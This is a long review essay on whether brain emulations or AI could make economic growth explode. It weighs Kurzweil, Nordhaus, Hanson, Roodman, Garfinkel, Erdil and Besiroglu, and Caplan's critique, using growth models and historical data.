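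Individual technologies usually follow an S-shaped curve rather than growing exponentially for ever. They improve slowly at first, then quickly, then level off. Kurzweil agrees, and in 2001 he predicted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019. But he argues that a new paradigm takes over whenever an old one nears its limits. Computing had already moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits next, possibly made from carbon nanotubes. He argues that technological evolution, unlike a rabbit population that runs out of food, draws on its own growing stock of tools and on human ingenuity, and will not reach physical limits this century.

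Kurzweil's predictions about computing have held up fairly well. A commenter on *Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012), in which the economist John Quiggin republished an early review of Kurzweil's book, noted that processor clock speeds had been stuck near 3 gigahertz since about 2002. Doubling every two years would have taken them to nearly 100. Chip makers put more processors to work in parallel instead, so computing power per dollar kept rising. Kurzweil had also predicted that supercomputers would reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2010. The fastest machine of 2016 performed 9.3 × 10^16. The growth rate of the preceding decade implies that the record passed his figure in about 2013 or 2014, three or four years late, which is a good result for an extrapolation of this kind.

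Still, four past changes of computing paradigm do not guarantee that the next will arrive on time. Kurzweil's projection also switches in 2000 to counting the simple operations of neural networks, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional calculations. That switch alone accounts for about six years of the projected progress. New computing paradigms do not help industries that do not depend on computing. Quiggin pointed out that Americans often travelled more slowly than a generation earlier, and that a haircut took as long as it had a century before.

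Faster invention need not mean faster economic growth either. The economist Barkley Rosser, in a comment at Econlib (2005), observed that patents had been accelerating for decades with only minor changes in productivity growth, as one would expect if research has diminishing returns. Quiggin thought the effect on growth depended on how much more computing people would buy as it became cheaper. If the price halved and they bought less than twice as much, computing would shrink as a share of the economy and eventually become a free good with little effect on growth. If they bought more than twice as much, computing's share would rise and could raise the growth rate of the whole economy towards that of the computer industry. He cited communications as a precedent, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990, when the industry went digital. He did not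 think the singularity was near, but he would not rule out the second case.

### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus turned this question into a model and checked it against American data. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, starts from the observation that an economy cannot run on information alone, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. Let Y be output, K the stock of information capital such as computers and software, A its rapidly improving productivity, and L everything else, which he treats as labour. Then

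Y = F(AK, L)

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms can use one input in place of another. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and better computers eventually make almost no difference to growth. At exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate. Above 1, firms shift steadily towards information capital until output is nearly proportional to AK. If firms invest a fixed share s of output, and depreciation is small enough to ignore, then

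dK/dt ≈ scAK, where c is a constant and A grows exponentially

This has the same form as Kurzweil's equation for knowledge and the same doubly exponential solution. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, points out that growth in this model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

In Nordhaus's simulation, with constant labour, technology improving at 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of 1.25, economic growth exploded only after about 70 years. Wages exploded too, although labour's share of income shrank towards zero. He defined the singularity as the date when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, which in the simulation happens when capital receives about 80 per cent of all income. He then looked for six signs that the United States was on such a path.

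| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and only 1.0 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive; 80 per cent in about 2100, give or take 20 years |
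| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | A slow fall in the ratio since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | A rise, but from a low level | Positive; more than 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity gains in industries that use information technology | No broad acceleration in those industries | Negative |

Even the two positive results are weak. Nordhaus admits that economists do not understand why capital's share has risen, and some of them attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement errors. The projected dates come from extending trends in a straight line, which would miss any acceleration. The data end in about 2015, but they are still a serious problem for Kurzweil, who claimed in 2001 that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. In the most relevant figures Nordhaus could find, productivity growth had slowed since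 the 1950s.

The same tests are much weaker evidence against a break caused by emulation. They measure how well past computers replaced workers, and those computers took over some tasks but left others that only people could do. Nordhaus explains why the last step matters with the example of airline pilots. Output per pilot doubles when an airline goes from two pilots to one, and becomes infinite when it goes from one to none. An emulation that could do a whole job would take that last step for office work all at once. The elasticity of substitution would then jump well above 1, and the change might not show up beforehand in the data.

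## Has economic growth jumped before?

Hanson uses "singularity" to mean a switch to much faster economic growth. He thinks the world has already been through at least two, when people took up farming and when they industrialised, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil both put the singularity in the future. Hanson uses these past switches to estimate when a third might come and how fast the economy would grow after it.

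### Three speeds of growth

Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum that the number of human foragers grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million over roughly two million years, doubling about every 250,000 years. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and farming populations doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. In the last few centuries, the doubling time of world output fell to about 15 years, 60 times as fast as under farming. Hanson can compare population with output because most people before industry lived near subsistence, so output grew roughly in step with population.

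The move to farming took a few millennia and industrialisation took a few centuries, in each case less time than the economy had previously taken to double. A third switch on the same pattern would take less than 15 years. Hanson calculated that if it were as gradual, in relative terms, as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. It might then grow a millionfold in two more years.

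Hanson had fitted curves to the history of world output in his earlier paper on growth modes, which he revised in 2000. He took a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, replaced its oldest figures, and got 54 data points going back to two million B.C. A sum of four exponentials fits them with an average error of 1.8 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola. But one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no obvious era and seems to be there only to smooth the Industrial Revolution.

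Hanson preferred a fit with three modes, joined by a formula that allows each switch to be sharp or gradual:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode and y the new one. If a = 1, the formula adds them. A large value makes the switch abrupt, and a value near zero makes it gradual. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories.

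| Era | Doubling time in IEEE Spectrum | Doubling time in Hanson's three-mode fit | Doublings in IEEE Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | Not given | 34 million years | 16 |
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | 224,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | 909 years | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | 6.3 years | 10 by 2008 |

### A week or three months?

In 2008, Hanson forecast a doubling time between a week and a month. His own speed-up factors of 60 and 250, applied to a doubling time of 15 years, give three weeks to three months. The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that he started from the 6.3-year doubling time in the table. In the three-mode fit, the world reaches the midpoint of its switch to industry only in 2020, so a 15-year doubling time is still falling toward 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 and 250 gives 38 days and nine days, close to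 the published range.

Hanson's date for the next jump supports this explanation. He assumes that each era lasts for a similar number of doublings. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times by 2008, more than the foraging or farming economies did, so on that comparison the jump is overdue. Animal brains, whose growth he treats as a more speculative earlier era, went through 16 doublings, and he writes that matching this number would put the jump around 2075. If the six remaining doublings take 15 years each, they will end in about 2098. If growth speeds up as the three-mode fit implies, they will end in the mid-2070s.

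Hanson does not say that he calculated the range this way, and if he did, he mixed two sets of figures. The factor of 60 is based on an industrial economy that doubles every 15 years. With a doubling time of 6.3 years, the jump from farming to industry was 144-fold, so the 2000 paper forecasts that the next doubling time will be 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

The 6.3-year figure also looks wrong so far. The two modes count equally at the midpoint of the switch, so in 2020 the economy should have been growing at about half the full industrial speed and doubling about every 12.5 years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. The range of three weeks to three months is therefore the better founded of the two, and recalculating it from a 19-year doubling time would give four weeks to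 nearly four months. Even an economy that doubled every four months would grow eightfold in a year.

The forecast has always been uncertain. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message announcing an early version of the work, puts the next doubling time between one month and four years. The sum of four exponentials gives about the same range because it treats the puzzling 58-year term as a separate mode and so includes some small jumps. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, the pattern only "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. The 2008 article opens confidently, with Hanson expecting a discontinuity bigger than the last two, but the magazine was partly responsible for that wording. Hanson wrote on his blog that his last draft had said one "may follow".

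The dates are even less certain. Depending on the fit and how one counts doublings, the 2000 paper puts the next jump anywhere from 1963 to 2162. Hanson also tested both fits using only data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual figure of 37. The three-mode fit that he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the midpoint of industrialisation in 2060. But its estimate of the final doubling time hardly changed, and Hanson concluded that this method estimates growth rates more easily than dates.

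### What could cause a third jump?

The historical pattern does not show what would cause the next jump, and Hanson admits that nobody knows precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution arose. His argument about the cause comes from economic theory. At first, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he found it hard to see how any single technology could bring about very fast growth. Production needs many inputs, and when one becomes cheap the others still limit output. If generating electricity cost almost nothing, for example, consumers would still pay for its delivery, which makes up most of the price. To change the economy's growth rate, a technology would have to raise the return on nearly every kind of investment, including the least profitable one that anybody still thinks worth making.

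By 2008 Hanson thought that a cheap replacement for human workers could make growth jump again, because it would relieve a shortage that affects every industry. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and Hanson counts much of the rest as indirect payment for labour, such as profits that reflect an entrepreneur's earlier work. By contrast, farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up a small percentage of a rich economy. Even radical nanotechnology would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than 10 per cent of American output.

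An emulation as capable as the person it copies would be a general replacement for human workers, but so would designed AI of equal ability. Hanson favoured emulation because he guessed that copying a brain was the best chance of getting human-level machines within a century, a guess unrelated to growth rates. Farming and industry did not replace human workers in general, so the past jumps give little evidence of how much growth would jump if machines did.

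### Guesses about ancient populations

Two jumps are a small sample, and the records are poor. For the forager era, Hanson had two population estimates from before 10,000 B.C., one for two million B.C. and one he dated to 750,000 B.C. He cites geneticists who could not reject steady exponential growth over the period, but this is weaker than positive evidence for it.

For the farming era, De Long relied on the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). He estimated output from population by assuming a simple relation between population growth and income per head. Guinnane (2021) examined the atlas's methods in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* and concluded that for most countries the figures before 1500 are "little more than guesses". McEvedy and Jones estimated Burma's population back to 400 B.C., although the quantitative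 record they cite starts with a count of houses in 1783. For 35 per cent of countries, they assumed the same percentage growth between the years 1 and 1000.

Guinnane found that McEvedy and Jones preferred their own world population total for the year 1 partly because it fitted an "exponentially rising curve", which they believed everyone accepted as the best description of population growth. This is a particular problem for Hanson because, if they chose figures to fit an exponential, the steady 900-year doubling time of the farming era may partly reflect their assumption.

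### One accelerating curve

Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read the same history as a single acceleration with random disturbances. (He posted the 2020 text as a preprint in May 2026.) In his model the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, y:

growth rate of y = s y^B + δ + random shocks

Here s is a constant and δ covers influences such as depreciation. If B is zero, growth is exponential on average. If B is above zero, growth follows the hyperbolic curve described earlier, with r equal to 1 + B. Each shock changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift the whole path that follows.

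Using world output since 10,000 B.C., Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises the main growth term, s y^B, by 46 per cent. Most historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted model's predictions. In the model's projections, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

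Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse if growth destroys something essential, such as natural resources. He also argues that in standard growth models, steady growth almost never happens if every input (capital, people, skills and technology) depends on output. The economy tends either to shrink or to explode. Economists get steady growth by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model.

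Recent history is a problem for this reading too. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates a similar curve from different dates, and the extrapolations from 1300 to 1950 pointed to infinite growth in the late twentieth century. Roodman's median date also fits recent growth poorly. Ignoring shocks and depreciation, an explosion in 2047 with B at 0.55 would require growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, but the 19-year doubling he reports is growth of about 3.7 per cent.

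### Doubts about both readings

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel compared the accelerating curve with the view that growth changed abruptly around the Industrial Revolution. He found very little support for a long-standing hyperbolic trend. The economist Michael Kremer had argued for such a trend in 1993, but as far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 B.C. all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel estimated the equivalent of B from population data up to 1700, he got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. This includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, but the upper end is close to Roodman's estimate for output. Garfinkel thought the data were too poor for the result to matter much either way.

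Garfinkel calls a series of three exponentials the neatest alternative to the hyperbola. But if growth was not hyperbolic, he thinks it was most likely messy within each era, with a rough ceiling on its speed, so his conclusion does not vindicate Hanson. He still finds big transitions plausible because the eras worked so differently. Foragers who kept moving could not accumulate much capital, and farming societies got most of their energy from plants and animals and did almost no organised research.

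Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that a model with three separate exponentials should fit better even if it is wrong, because it has more parameters. He added that it fits the relatively good data since 1500 terribly. He also thought Garfinkel's list of differences between farming and industrial societies counted against a sudden change, since many separate causes would normally change at different times. Garfinkel answered that these causes do seem to have changed within the same few centuries, and that one may have led to another. In the historian Robert Allen's account, for example, trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal then made labour-saving machines worth inventing.

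Christiano agreed about the ancient data and showed how much depends on them. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the preceding 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives roughly a hundredfold increase over the preceding 10,000 years, which is believable without any acceleration. He found it quite plausible that the estimate for the year 1 is wrong by a factor of two or more.

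In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman accepted that growth may speed up in episodes, and that those episodes may all be in the past. With only the data up to 1700, his model gives about a one in ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820, so the Industrial Revolution was faster than a smooth trend would suggest. But he pointed out that Hanson's pattern also leads to a singularity if it continues. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, and each doubling takes a hundredth as long as in the era before, infinitely many eras fit into a finite period. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the series within a few decades of the next jump.

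Recent work on productivity supports neither forecast. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence that total factor productivity, the part of output that measured capital and labour do not explain, rises by constant amounts rather than constant percentages, so its percentage growth slows over time. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that these increments became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. As in Hanson's account, there are occasional breaks, but percentage growth slows between them. These findings do not rule out a jump in total output, which also rises when an economy gets more workers.

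The supply of workers may also explain why the acceleration stopped. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* describes a feedback loop in which ideas raise output, output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. The loop stopped around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. Garfinkel's doubts apply here too, since he thinks such models overstate how much innovation drove growth before industrialization. But if the explanation is right, machines that could replace people in production and research would restore the loop, because the economy could again turn extra output into extra workers. Emulations would be such machines, so the argument for a speed-up does not depend on whether Hanson's or Roodman's curve fits the past.

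## Why would copied minds speed up growth?

Emulation would let investors build workers the way they now build factories and computers. Hanson first worked out the consequences in 1994 by following the career of an imaginary lawyer.

### The lawyer who copies herself

Hanson gives the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her spouse, job and paintings, and the copy would start with only her skills. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living, which depends largely on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living.

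When lawyers' wages are well above that minimum, a copy can borrow the price of its computer brain and body, start work immediately, and repay the loan out of its wages. The lender makes money and can offer the next copy the same deal, so copying continues until wages fall to about the lowest that any one capable upload lawyer will accept. This requires only enough willing uploads that they cannot conspire to keep wages up. The world ends up with more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of one woman, and many of the earlier lawyers are out of work.

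Copying would also spread to trades that no upload had trained in. An investor could pay for one upload to learn the trade and recover the cost by charging for its copies' work, much as software companies do. Hanson expected some delays. Uploads without good bodies would threaten programmers' jobs before janitors', and a family of near-identical copies might have few new ideas. People also learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, most of whom would at first be humans working at ordinary speed.

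Wages fall in this story while total wealth rises, because far more workers are producing things. Humans who own land, buildings or shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer, but those who own nothing would lose. Hanson thought politicians would do better to tax uploads and compensate the losers than to ban copying. The story includes no growth rate and no explanation of why these machines should change the economy more than earlier ones did.

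### A sea that reaches a plateau

Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without causing explosive growth. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson explained why emulations might be different by comparing the tasks in an economy to a landscape. The height of each point is people's advantage over machines at that task. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground. Machines do everything below sea level, and the sea rises as machines get cheaper or better.

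Automation affects workers in two ways. Machines replace people at some tasks, but they make human work more valuable at the tasks that remain, because doing one task better usually raises the value of doing the others well. When machines made cars cheap in the 1920s, car designers and machinists earned more, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less. So far the gains have mostly outweighed the losses, and each advance in automation has displaced relatively few workers.

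An emulation would have the whole range of its original's abilities, so its advantage or disadvantage against a human would be about the same for most tasks. Once hardware is cheap enough for an emulation to compete at one of these tasks, it can soon compete at nearly all of them. The timing would still vary somewhat between trades. An emulated surgeon needs no more computing power than an emulated clerk, so copying would be profitable first in the best-paid trades.

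Hanson gives three reasons why growth would then speed up. Firms could make workers much faster than families can raise them, which he thinks could alone double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing, which has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. Computers would also improve faster, because a bigger computer industry would have more users and more money for development. He guesses that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

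### The growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a working paper from about 2001, had already put most of this into a standard growth model. Output depends on four inputs:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so if α is 0.25, one per cent more labour produces about a quarter of one per cent more output. Unusually, the model splits labour into two parts, L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines intelligent enough to replace them.

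The lawyer's story follows from this equation. If labour increases tenfold while everything else stays fixed, and α is 0.25, output rises by 78 per cent but the competitive wage, αY/L, falls by 82 per cent. For fast growth to continue, machine workers must keep multiplying and other capital must grow with them.

How fast copied minds multiply depends on what investors find worth buying. Hanson assumes that investors demand a constant rate of interest. A computer must earn this interest and make up for the value it loses as computer prices fall. At 5 per cent interest, with prices halving every two years, a $100,000 machine must earn about $40,000 a year. Two years later, an equally good machine costs $50,000 and must earn only $20,000 a year. Once machines can replace people, the amount a machine must earn also sets the human wage, which then halves every two years too.

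To get the growth rate, write gX for the annual growth rate of any quantity X, and P for the price of a computer. The production equation becomes

gY = gA + α·gL + β·gK + γ·gM

Investors keep adding ordinary capital until it earns just the going rate of interest, which makes K grow at the same rate as output. They buy computers faster, because the return they need from each one falls along with its price, so M grows at gY − gP. (Since prices are falling, gP is negative.) Labour grows only at the human rate, gH, until machine workers become worth buying. After that, investors treat them like any other computer, and the whole labour force grows at gY − gP. Solving for gY gives

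gY = (gA + a·gH − c·gP) / (1 − β − c)

Before machine workers, a = α and c = γ. After them, a = 0 and c = α + γ.

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that technology improves by 1 per cent a year and the human population grows by 1.5 per cent. If computer prices halve every two years, growth jumps from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year. The table also shows two of his variants and two cases in which prices fall more slowly or not at all.

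| Assumption | Growth before machine workers | Growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer prices halve every two years | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| Prices halve every three years | 3.8% | 31% | 26 months |
| Prices stay constant | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Halving every two years, but some jobs stay human (a = 0.05) | 4.3% | 31% | 27 months |
| Halving every two years, with α, β and γ all 20 per cent higher | 4.3% | About 150% | Under 6 months |

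Much of the result comes from falling computer prices. If those prices stay constant, replacing every human worker raises growth by only about half. This is because Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 70 per cent. He chose such strong diminishing returns to keep his estimates conservative. Growth is faster with weaker diminishing returns, as the last row shows.

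He also replaced the sudden switch with a continuous range of jobs, each with its own human advantage. Suppose people's advantage over machines is three times as great at the 75th-percentile job as at the 25th. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22 per cent a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years. On a perfectly flat plateau, the same equations give about two years.

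In another variant, technology improves with production experience instead of at a fixed rate. If machines take over just enough work to lower a from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth becomes impossible and the growth rate rises without limit. These results are too sensitive to take literally, since a small error in any of the exponents would move the threshold a long way, but they do show that the fixed-rate version leaves out a feedback that could matter a great deal.

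Hanson defended his 45 per cent by citing one of his early extrapolations from past growth, which pointed to the economy doubling every one or two years from around 2025. This has not happened. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they revised in September 2025, report that extending Nordhaus's tests to 2025 does not change his negative conclusions. They add that, under a theory of sudden automation, such data would give little advance warning.

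U can stand for emulations or designed AI, since the model doesn't depend on where the machine workers come from. Most later research on growth under full automation is about designed AI, but it also applies to emulations of equal ability and cost.

### What a copy must cost

Growth can also take off without falling computer prices, if machine workers are cheap enough to begin with. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show this with a model that has no technical progress and no diminishing returns, so doubling labour and capital doubles output. The economy grows by investing part of its output in more machine workers and more equipment for them. With American figures for capital and labour, growth passes 30 per cent a year, their threshold for "explosive", if

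cost of one machine worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They take 10^15 calculations per second as a best guess for the human brain, which at the hardware prices they use comes to about $15,000 per worker. An economy would then need to invest about 20 per cent of its output, which is ordinary for a rich country. If the brain's work takes ten times as much computing, the economy would have to invest everything it produces.

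These numbers apply to software as efficient as the brain, but an emulation would need more computing power. At Kurzweil's figure of 10^19 calculations per second for simulating every synapse, one worker would cost $150 million at the same prices. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware prices halve roughly every 2.5 years, and at that rate the cost would take 33 years to fall to $15,000. Early emulations could therefore work well and still have little effect on growth, except perhaps in a few jobs where one exceptional person is extremely valuable.

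Trammell and Korinek, building on Hanson, point out that if ordinary growth keeps raising wages while the cost of a machine worker stays the same, the machine will eventually be cheaper than a human worker, even if it is expensive at first.

### Land, energy and hands

Machine workers cannot produce everything an economy needs. Land is fixed, for example, and so are the total amounts of most minerals. Trammell and Korinek estimate how much this matters by adding a fixed resource to a model with perfect machine workers. If the resource's share of income is constant, the long-run growth rate is

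gY = gA / (resource share)

Natural resources now receive less than 5 per cent of income. If their share stayed at 5 per cent, the economy would grow 20 times as fast as technology improves, compared with about 1.5 times when human labour is also fixed. Fixed resources would therefore limit growth but still allow it to speed up more than tenfold. However, if nothing can replace a scarce resource, its share rises as everything else becomes plentiful, and growth eventually slows.

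Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that sunlight would allow energy use to grow about a thousandfold, and that buildings and cities cover only about 1.5 per cent of the Earth's habitable land. They conclude that output could grow a hundredfold before land or energy ran short, even if the economy used them no more efficiently than today. At 45 per cent growth a year, that would take about ten years.

Physical work is a more immediate problem. Hans Moravec observed that moving and handling objects is harder for machines than reasoning. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends this idea to growth theory. It defines a task as a bottleneck if output cannot grow forever unless the amount of the task done keeps growing too, or the value of each extra unit of it rises without limit. If there is even one essential physical task that machines can never do at any price, people will keep working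 however much computing power there is.

This objection is weaker against emulation than against designed AI. An emulated plumber would already know how to use a wrench, so engineers would only need to supply a good enough body. That body would still cost money. Erdil and Besiroglu put today's industrial robots at around $100,000 each. Until good bodies were cheap, emulations could design equipment and direct human workers, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests AI systems might. The number of those workers would then limit how fast the economy could build.

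Construction also takes time, but Hanson's model assumes that new capital is available instantly. Erdil and Besiroglu's best precedent is China, which sustained growth of around 10 per cent a year and reached 15 per cent in exceptional years. Growth of 30 per cent would be twice that peak, which seems possible with an unlimited supply of skilled labour, but there is no precedent for anything much faster.

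### Work that stays human

Some customers will want a human to provide a service even if machines can do it better. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. Trammell and Korinek cite a list of services that might stay human for similar reasons, including childcare, sport, the arts and religion. If customers treat these services as essential, the shortage of human workers could hold back the whole economy.

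Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how far output could rise before this happened. Suppose machines can do unlimited amounts of everything except a fraction f of tasks, and all the human workers move into those. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

With 10 per cent of tasks left to humans and σ at 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. With 25 per cent and σ at one-third, which they consider pessimistic, it rises eightfold. An eightfold rise counts as explosive growth only if it takes less than eight years. The formula overstates the short-run rise because machine labour is limited at first. They estimate that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers, even if each needed only 10^15 calculations per second.

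In the formula, output rises once, and growth then depends again on the remaining human work. So human-only jobs might not prevent a sudden jump, but they could end it after three to seven doublings. The jump doesn't end this way in Hanson's own variant because he keeps the human share of production fixed at 0.05, which amounts to assuming that σ equals 1.

Economists disagree about how long such bottlenecks would last, mainly because they disagree about whether automation will eventually reach the last essential tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises models in which a few "weak links" hold growth back even after AI has automated much of production and research. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), runaway growth is possible even though machines and people complement each other at any given moment, because more data and capital keep extending the range of tasks machines can do.

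Emulation would make faster growth more likely, because machines with all of a person's abilities could do nearly every task except those where the customer insists on a human. New kinds of work would not help human workers much, since Trammell and Korinek argue that such machines could also do any new task that people can do.

### Permits and bans

Governments could slow the process without banning emulation. They could require a human lawyer in every courtroom or a human doctor in every hospital, which would increase f, or they could take years to approve each power station. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because any country that allowed machine workers would gain great wealth and military power. They expect controls to resemble those on nuclear weapons, which have slowed proliferation without stopping it.

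Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example of leaky controls is England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, the law restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got machines, blueprints and people out anyway, and the government eventually gave up. Industrialisation still took decades to spread, which is very long compared with a doubling time of 18 months. They forecast whether explosive growth will happen by 2100, so a rule that postponed it by thirty years would hardly affect their conclusion. That delay would matter a great deal to anyone expecting a sudden take-off soon after the first emulation.

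They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI automates nearly all work, and that any probability below 20 per cent is unreasonably low. They also advise against high confidence either way, because the forecast applies growth models to conditions far outside those in which anyone has tested them.

### Doubling every month?

In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about the society that emulations would form, Hanson assumed that their economy would double every month, which is far faster than the growth in his own model. Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason, called the monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" in a review for Econlib.

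Caplan quotes two arguments for the figure, one based on the pattern of past growth jumps and the other on 3D printers. Some of these printers could print half of their own parts in about three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in five weeks. Caplan replies that hundreds of bottlenecks slow such growth in the real world, including zoning, scarce resources, and any crucial task that emulations turn out to do badly. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate.

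Hanson answered that one could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles may have delayed those changes, but people overcame them, and his book was mainly about what happens after that. In his rejoinder on Econlib (2016), Caplan wrote that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He put the chance of such growth at no more than one in a million, even if emulations arrive, and predicted that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

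Caplan is right to single out the monthly figure. If computer prices halve every two years, the exponents in Hanson's formula would have to add up to about 0.98 instead of 0.77 to produce it. Diminishing returns would have to almost vanish, and builders would have to put up factories and power stations within weeks. At that rate, the economy would complete the hundredfold expansion that land and energy allow at today's efficiency in less than seven months. Emulations need little space, so they could use land far more efficiently than people do, but they would still need energy and cooling. The printer argument also leaves out the supply of materials and power, and the time it takes to find a use for each new machine.

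Caplan's forecast is also hard to defend. In Hanson's formula, growth only doubles if about four-fifths of labour's contribution to production stays human. That might be true for the first few years, or in a country with strict rules, but it would be odd once emulations can do most jobs as well as people and more cheaply. Most work by economists supports a growth rate between the two forecasts, perhaps ten times today's.

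Caplan's other main criticism matters less for growth. He expects employers to copy the most docile and "robot-like" people and treat them as slaves, and in *My Questions For Bryan* he says the whole analysis depends on who gets copied. This would greatly change how emulations lived, but docile workers can produce just as much. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan conceded that robot-like emulations would strengthen one of Hanson's reasons for expecting faster growth, namely that an emulation economy would replace inefficient workers and methods more aggressively.

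Bill Woolsey, a reader of the first review, asked what emulations would produce more of each month, and for whom. Hanson replied in the comments that they would mostly produce what they need to subsist, such as computers, energy and cooling. An economy could therefore double many times by housing more emulations while the supply of goods and services for humans grew much more slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth is harder to achieve if statistics leave out what the machines consume. But they note that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people in their own country would increase output enormously without any new technology.

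## How abruptly would emulations arrive?

Emulations speed up growth only once they cost less than the people they replace. That could happen as soon as the first one works or decades later, and people might have years of notice or almost none. Much depends on whether engineers finish the scanners, the neuron models or the computers last. The first emulation needs all three, and those finished early keep improving until the last is ready.

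### The last piece

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, neuroscientists will be able to scan and model whole brains before they have computers that can run large ones, so they will emulate small animals first. A working mouse emulation would show everyone that a human one was coming, and they could estimate roughly when from the price of computers. The first human emulation would need the biggest computer its builders could afford, so there would be only one copy, perhaps a slow one, and only a government or a very rich company could pay for it.

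Suppose accurate neuron models are the last requirement for emulation to be met. Laboratories already have human scans and plenty of computing power, but even their animal emulations fail because their neuron models contain an error about how cells behave. Once somebody finds the error, mouse and human emulations might start working within months of each other. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, warns that such a breakthrough could come when most people have stopped watching a field that seemed stalled. Many copies could run on the first day, and if computers had become cheap enough, a small firm could afford to run one.

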